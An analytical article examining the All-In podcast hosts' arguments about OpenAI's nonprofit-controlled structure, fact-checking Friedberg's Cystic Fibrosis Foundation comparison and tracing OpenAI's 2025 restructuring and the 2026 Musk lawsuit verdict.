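In the December episode, Sacks went beyond calling OpenAI's directors incompetent and said their failure discredited the whole idea of putting a charity in charge of an AI company. As he told it, OpenAI hadn't trusted the profit motive with AGI, so it had wanted a board of "wise elders" who stood to gain nothing and could shut the business down if necessary. He said people without a profit motive don't "all of a sudden become noble" but pursue other agendas, mostly political ones.

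Sacks cited Adam Smith's remark that we can rely on the butcher and the baker for our dinner because they profit from supplying it. Calacanis added that shares give everyone in a company the same goal, and complained that OpenAI's board had included no venture capitalists. Friedberg joined in only to mock the chart of OpenAI's structure, in which Calacanis counted eight arrows. As Calacanis and Sacks agreed that a chart with more than two arrows is crazy, Friedberg added, "You're fucked," according to Fireflies' transcript.

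Smith's example of the butcher applies poorly to AGI, because the butcher's customers can judge the meat and go elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's founders were worried about harm to people who had never bought anything from the company. The profit motive united OpenAI's staff and investors in November 2023, but it gave them a reason to want Altman back regardless of what he had told the directors. Sacks's argument about the structure was stronger, since directors with no financial stake had tried and failed to overrule hundreds of people who had a large one.

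### Friedberg's defence of the structure

Friedberg gave his own opinion three months later, in the March episode, when the hosts discussed Musk's lawsuit. Musk complained that he had given money to an open-source charity that then became a closed, profit-seeking business. Calacanis asked Friedberg what he thought and invited him to make the best case for OpenAI. Some of what followed may be advocacy, though Friedberg presented it as his own view.

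Friedberg began with emails that OpenAI had just published, which he said showed that Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit subsidiary that could raise billions of dollars from outside. He gave Musk "extraordinary credit" for seeing this so early, since neither Musk nor the other donors could have paid for the work. Another host, probably Palihapitiya, objected that the emails didn't entitle OpenAI to break the law.

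Friedberg answered with the example of his sister's employer, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestive system. The foundation had funded research for decades before concluding that only a market could attract enough capital to find a cure. In Friedberg's account, it invested $40 million in Aurora Biosciences in 2000 and another $60 million after Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora. US regulators approved the resulting drug in 2012, and the foundation then sold its interest for $3.3 billion, 33 times its investment. Friedberg called this the benchmark for "venture philanthropy", in which a charity invests in a for-profit company to advance the charity's purpose.

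Friedberg's story is mostly accurate. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model* confirms the first $40 million and adds that only two drug companies had returned the foundation's calls. The sale price is also right, but the total investment was probably larger than Friedberg said. WHYY's *With big money comes big questions for Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* and Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion* both put it at $150 million, which makes the return 22-fold, the multiple Fortune (2015) reported. Friedberg may have got his figure from news reports like Medical Xpress' *Foundation sells $3.3B in Vertex drug royalties* (2014), which put the investment at "more than $100 million".

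Even the 22-fold figure covers only the foundation's most successful investment. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*, the foundation eventually put $450 million into a range of drug companies. Measured against that total, the $3.3 billion was about a sevenfold return, which is still excellent.

Friedberg's other mistake matters more for the comparison with OpenAI. He said the foundation had sold its "interest in this for-profit entity", but Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2014) describes the sale of royalty rights, held by a nonprofit affiliate, to the investment firm Royalty Pharma. A royalty gives its holder a share of a drug's sales but no say in who runs the drug company.

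### His two tests

Friedberg used this example to ask whether OpenAI's nonprofit owned a meaningful piece of the for-profit company and whether it still did charitable work. He didn't know the answer to the first question, and he thought the second was the one the courts would care about. If the nonprofit was only a shell that held an interest in a business, he saw "a real question" about its charitable status.

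Friedberg thought a charity had to use a certain amount of its assets each year to keep that status. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor or family, must pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investment assets a year. A foundation and its insiders together also generally can't hold more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. Neither rule applies to public charities, and OpenAI had registered as one. Friedberg's second test was therefore a sensible way to question whether OpenAI's nonprofit deserved its status, but it wasn't a fixed legal threshold.

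The test is also stricter than his own example requires. When the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid a company to look for a drug, the payment was itself charitable work, because finding a drug was the charity's purpose. OpenAI could make the same argument about developing AGI safely. Friedberg was asking what other charitable work the nonprofit did, which assumes the company was only an investment. Whether that assumption is fair depends on whether the nonprofit makes the company behave differently from any other technology business.

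Friedberg said he didn't mean to speak out of turn and didn't know enough, but that this was the only way he would look at the case.

### The other hosts' objections

Calacanis pointed out that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation hadn't discovered the drug itself. Friedberg agreed, and said he thought the foundation had handed over some research that was already public, but it had funded an independent company. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had transferred its own employees and technology to the for-profit company, and the employees had then sold about $2 billion of their equity. Calacanis said the most cynical interpretation was that this was stealing. Sacks thought that word was too harsh for people who had created all the value.

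Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, also says in the podcast interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that the nonprofit's employees "got moved down to the for-profit". She draws a different lesson from this, that hardly anyone was left to stand up for the nonprofit when Altman was fired.

Friedberg replied to Calacanis that most of OpenAI's intellectual property dated from after the creation of the for-profit company. He thought what mattered was whether the nonprofit had received fair value for what it handed over at the time, and he guessed that its rights in the new structure were meant to provide that value. He was right about the dates, since GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came after 2019. However, the most valuable thing the nonprofit handed over was probably its research team, and a fair price for that is hard to estimate.

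Calacanis cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as an example of how a charity can properly own a company. By his account, Mozilla kept separate boards for its foundation and its company, sent the profits back to the foundation and paid employees higher salaries instead of giving them equity. The tax authorities still investigated it for years. He said he had found a similarly clean arrangement at Samasource, which also had a charity and a company.

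Mozilla shows that a charity can own a successful technology company without making its staff rich. But Mozilla did not need outside investors because, as Calacanis said, Google was paying it hundreds of millions of dollars a year for search traffic. OpenAI needed billions before it had a product to sell, and it was competing for researchers with companies that offered equity. If OpenAI had followed Mozilla's model, it might have been a better charity, but it would probably have been a much smaller AI developer.

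Calacanis also thought OpenAI could have kept its models open and asked Microsoft for a donation. Friedberg answered that private investors need some prospect of a return. He doubted that open-source models had ever been part of the mission, and asked the others to correct him if he was wrong. He was partly wrong, because OpenAI stated in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". The promise was loose, but it went beyond what Friedberg called "anecdotal conversation".

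Palihapitiya cared more about tax than about who had promised what to Musk. He thought that if founders could use tax-deductible donations to build a technology inside a charity and then move it into a company, others would copy them. He expected California, the US Treasury and the tax authorities to take an interest. He had seen something similar at Facebook, which moved intellectual property to Ireland at a price that later looked far too low and spent years in a dispute with the Internal Revenue Service.

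The loophole is real, but it was small in OpenAI's case. Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million in total, a tiny fraction of what Microsoft alone later invested, and Microsoft couldn't deduct its investment as a gift.

Palihapitiya also used OpenAI's chart to try to answer Friedberg's first question. He guessed that the nonprofit owned between 5 and 20 per cent of the for-profit company, and said that a share nearer 1 per cent would look "a little bit more sketch".

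Sacks's advice was to "never innovate on structure", because it only creates legal problems. He thought OpenAI was now trapped, because its nonprofit directors hadn't understood start-ups, but replacing them made it easier for Musk to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. One of the hosts asked Friedberg whether removing them had crossed a tripwire. Someone said yes, but All-In's transcript doesn't label speakers, so it may not have been Friedberg. Sacks would have turned OpenAI into an ordinary company and given both Musk and Altman shares.

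### Funding a company and governing one

None of these objections quite addresses the main weakness of Friedberg's comparison, which is that the two nonprofits had different purposes. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation wanted a drug. It paid an outside firm to look for one, and once the drug existed, the foundation could sell its royalties without giving up anything it needed. It never had to decide whether Vertex's chief executive was honest or whether a product was too dangerous to release. OpenAI's nonprofit existed partly to make such decisions, and it could not have made them after selling its whole interest, even for a 33-fold return.

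Even the simpler relationship between the foundation and Vertex caused some discomfort. The drug, Kalydeco, cost about $300,000 a year when it came out, and a charity that owns royalties earns more when patients and their insurers pay more. Scientific American reported concerns that industry ties could bias the charity's mission. Robert Beall, the foundation's president, told WHYY that "No one's profiting here" and that the money would go back to patients. The foundation could also end the conflict by selling its royalties. It sold royalties in 2014 and the ones it had kept in 2020.

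Friedberg showed that a charity may invest in a business and profit from it, which few people disputed. A nonprofit could pass both of his charity-law tests, with a large stake and a generous grants programme, and still be unable to stop its company from releasing an unsafe model. Sacks did address that problem, although one failed board is weak evidence that no such board could work.

### The nonprofit after 2025

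Calacanis had asked in December whether Altman would make OpenAI a for-profit company and give the nonprofit some of the equity. Sacks thought there might be tax problems. OpenAI explored a similar plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but dropped it in May 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated.

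The restructuring OpenAI completed that October turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the foundation will get more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation.

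OpenAI therefore passes Friedberg's first test, because the nonprofit's share is meaningful, and bigger than Palihapitiya had guessed. But it may not be fair. If OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the future it says it is trying to bring about, the nonprofit's old right to all profits above the investors' cap could have been worth far more than 26 per cent. The nonprofit is better off with ordinary shares if OpenAI is only moderately successful, since investors might have taken nearly everything under the old terms.

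The second test is harder to apply. The foundation has announced a $25 billion commitment, part of it for curing diseases and part for making society more resilient to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation has begun making grants, including a round of $40.5 million. This is real charitable work, so the nonprofit is no longer the empty shell that Friedberg worried about. But that round was only about 0.03 per cent of the foundation's wealth, and a private foundation of the same size would have to pay out around $6.5 billion a year. Much of the wealth is in OpenAI shares, which the foundation can't easily spend.

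Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of the foundation's critics, asked in the same article whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Friedberg's tests do not cover the foundation's independence, but the attorneys general considered it. Under the terms they accepted, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

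The power to halt a release is an improvement on 2023, when the directors used their most drastic measure and fired a popular chief executive. Delaying a product is much less likely to provoke a mass resignation. The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, unlike at Mozilla, where Calacanis admired the separation. If the company's directors make a bad decision about safety, most of the people who could overrule them will be the ones who made it.

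### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Friedberg expected the courts to ask whether OpenAI's nonprofit "still does nonprofit stuff", but they never reached that question. Just before the trial in April 2026, Musk's lawyers dropped 24 of their 26 claims and kept only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). Musk, who had donated about $38 million, wanted any award to go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman.

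The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed the case that day, 18 May, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't establish that the for-profit company was a proper use of a charity's assets. The attorneys general came closer to examining that in 2025, but negotiated conditions instead of seeking a ruling.

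Friedberg's emphasis on the emails has held up better than his prediction about the courts. Whether Musk had sued in time depended in part on when he learned of the plans, and PBS News Hour reported that Altman and the other co-founders said he had known all along. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next. OpenAI was defending itself, and Musk could have agreed to a for-profit company without agreeing to the one OpenAI eventually built. Still, Musk never objected simply to a charity going into business.

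It is unclear whether Friedberg has changed his mind since March 2024. The show discussed the planned conversion for about nine minutes that September, according to its episode notes (All-In, 2024), and returned to the subject when Musk was a guest in October 2025. All-In's *OpenAI Misses Targets, Codex vs Claude, Elon vs Sam Trial* (2026), released on 1 May during the trial, has a ten-minute segment on the case. The notes for these episodes list topics and times but not what each host thought. The notes for the 22 May episode, four days after the verdict, list no segment on the case.
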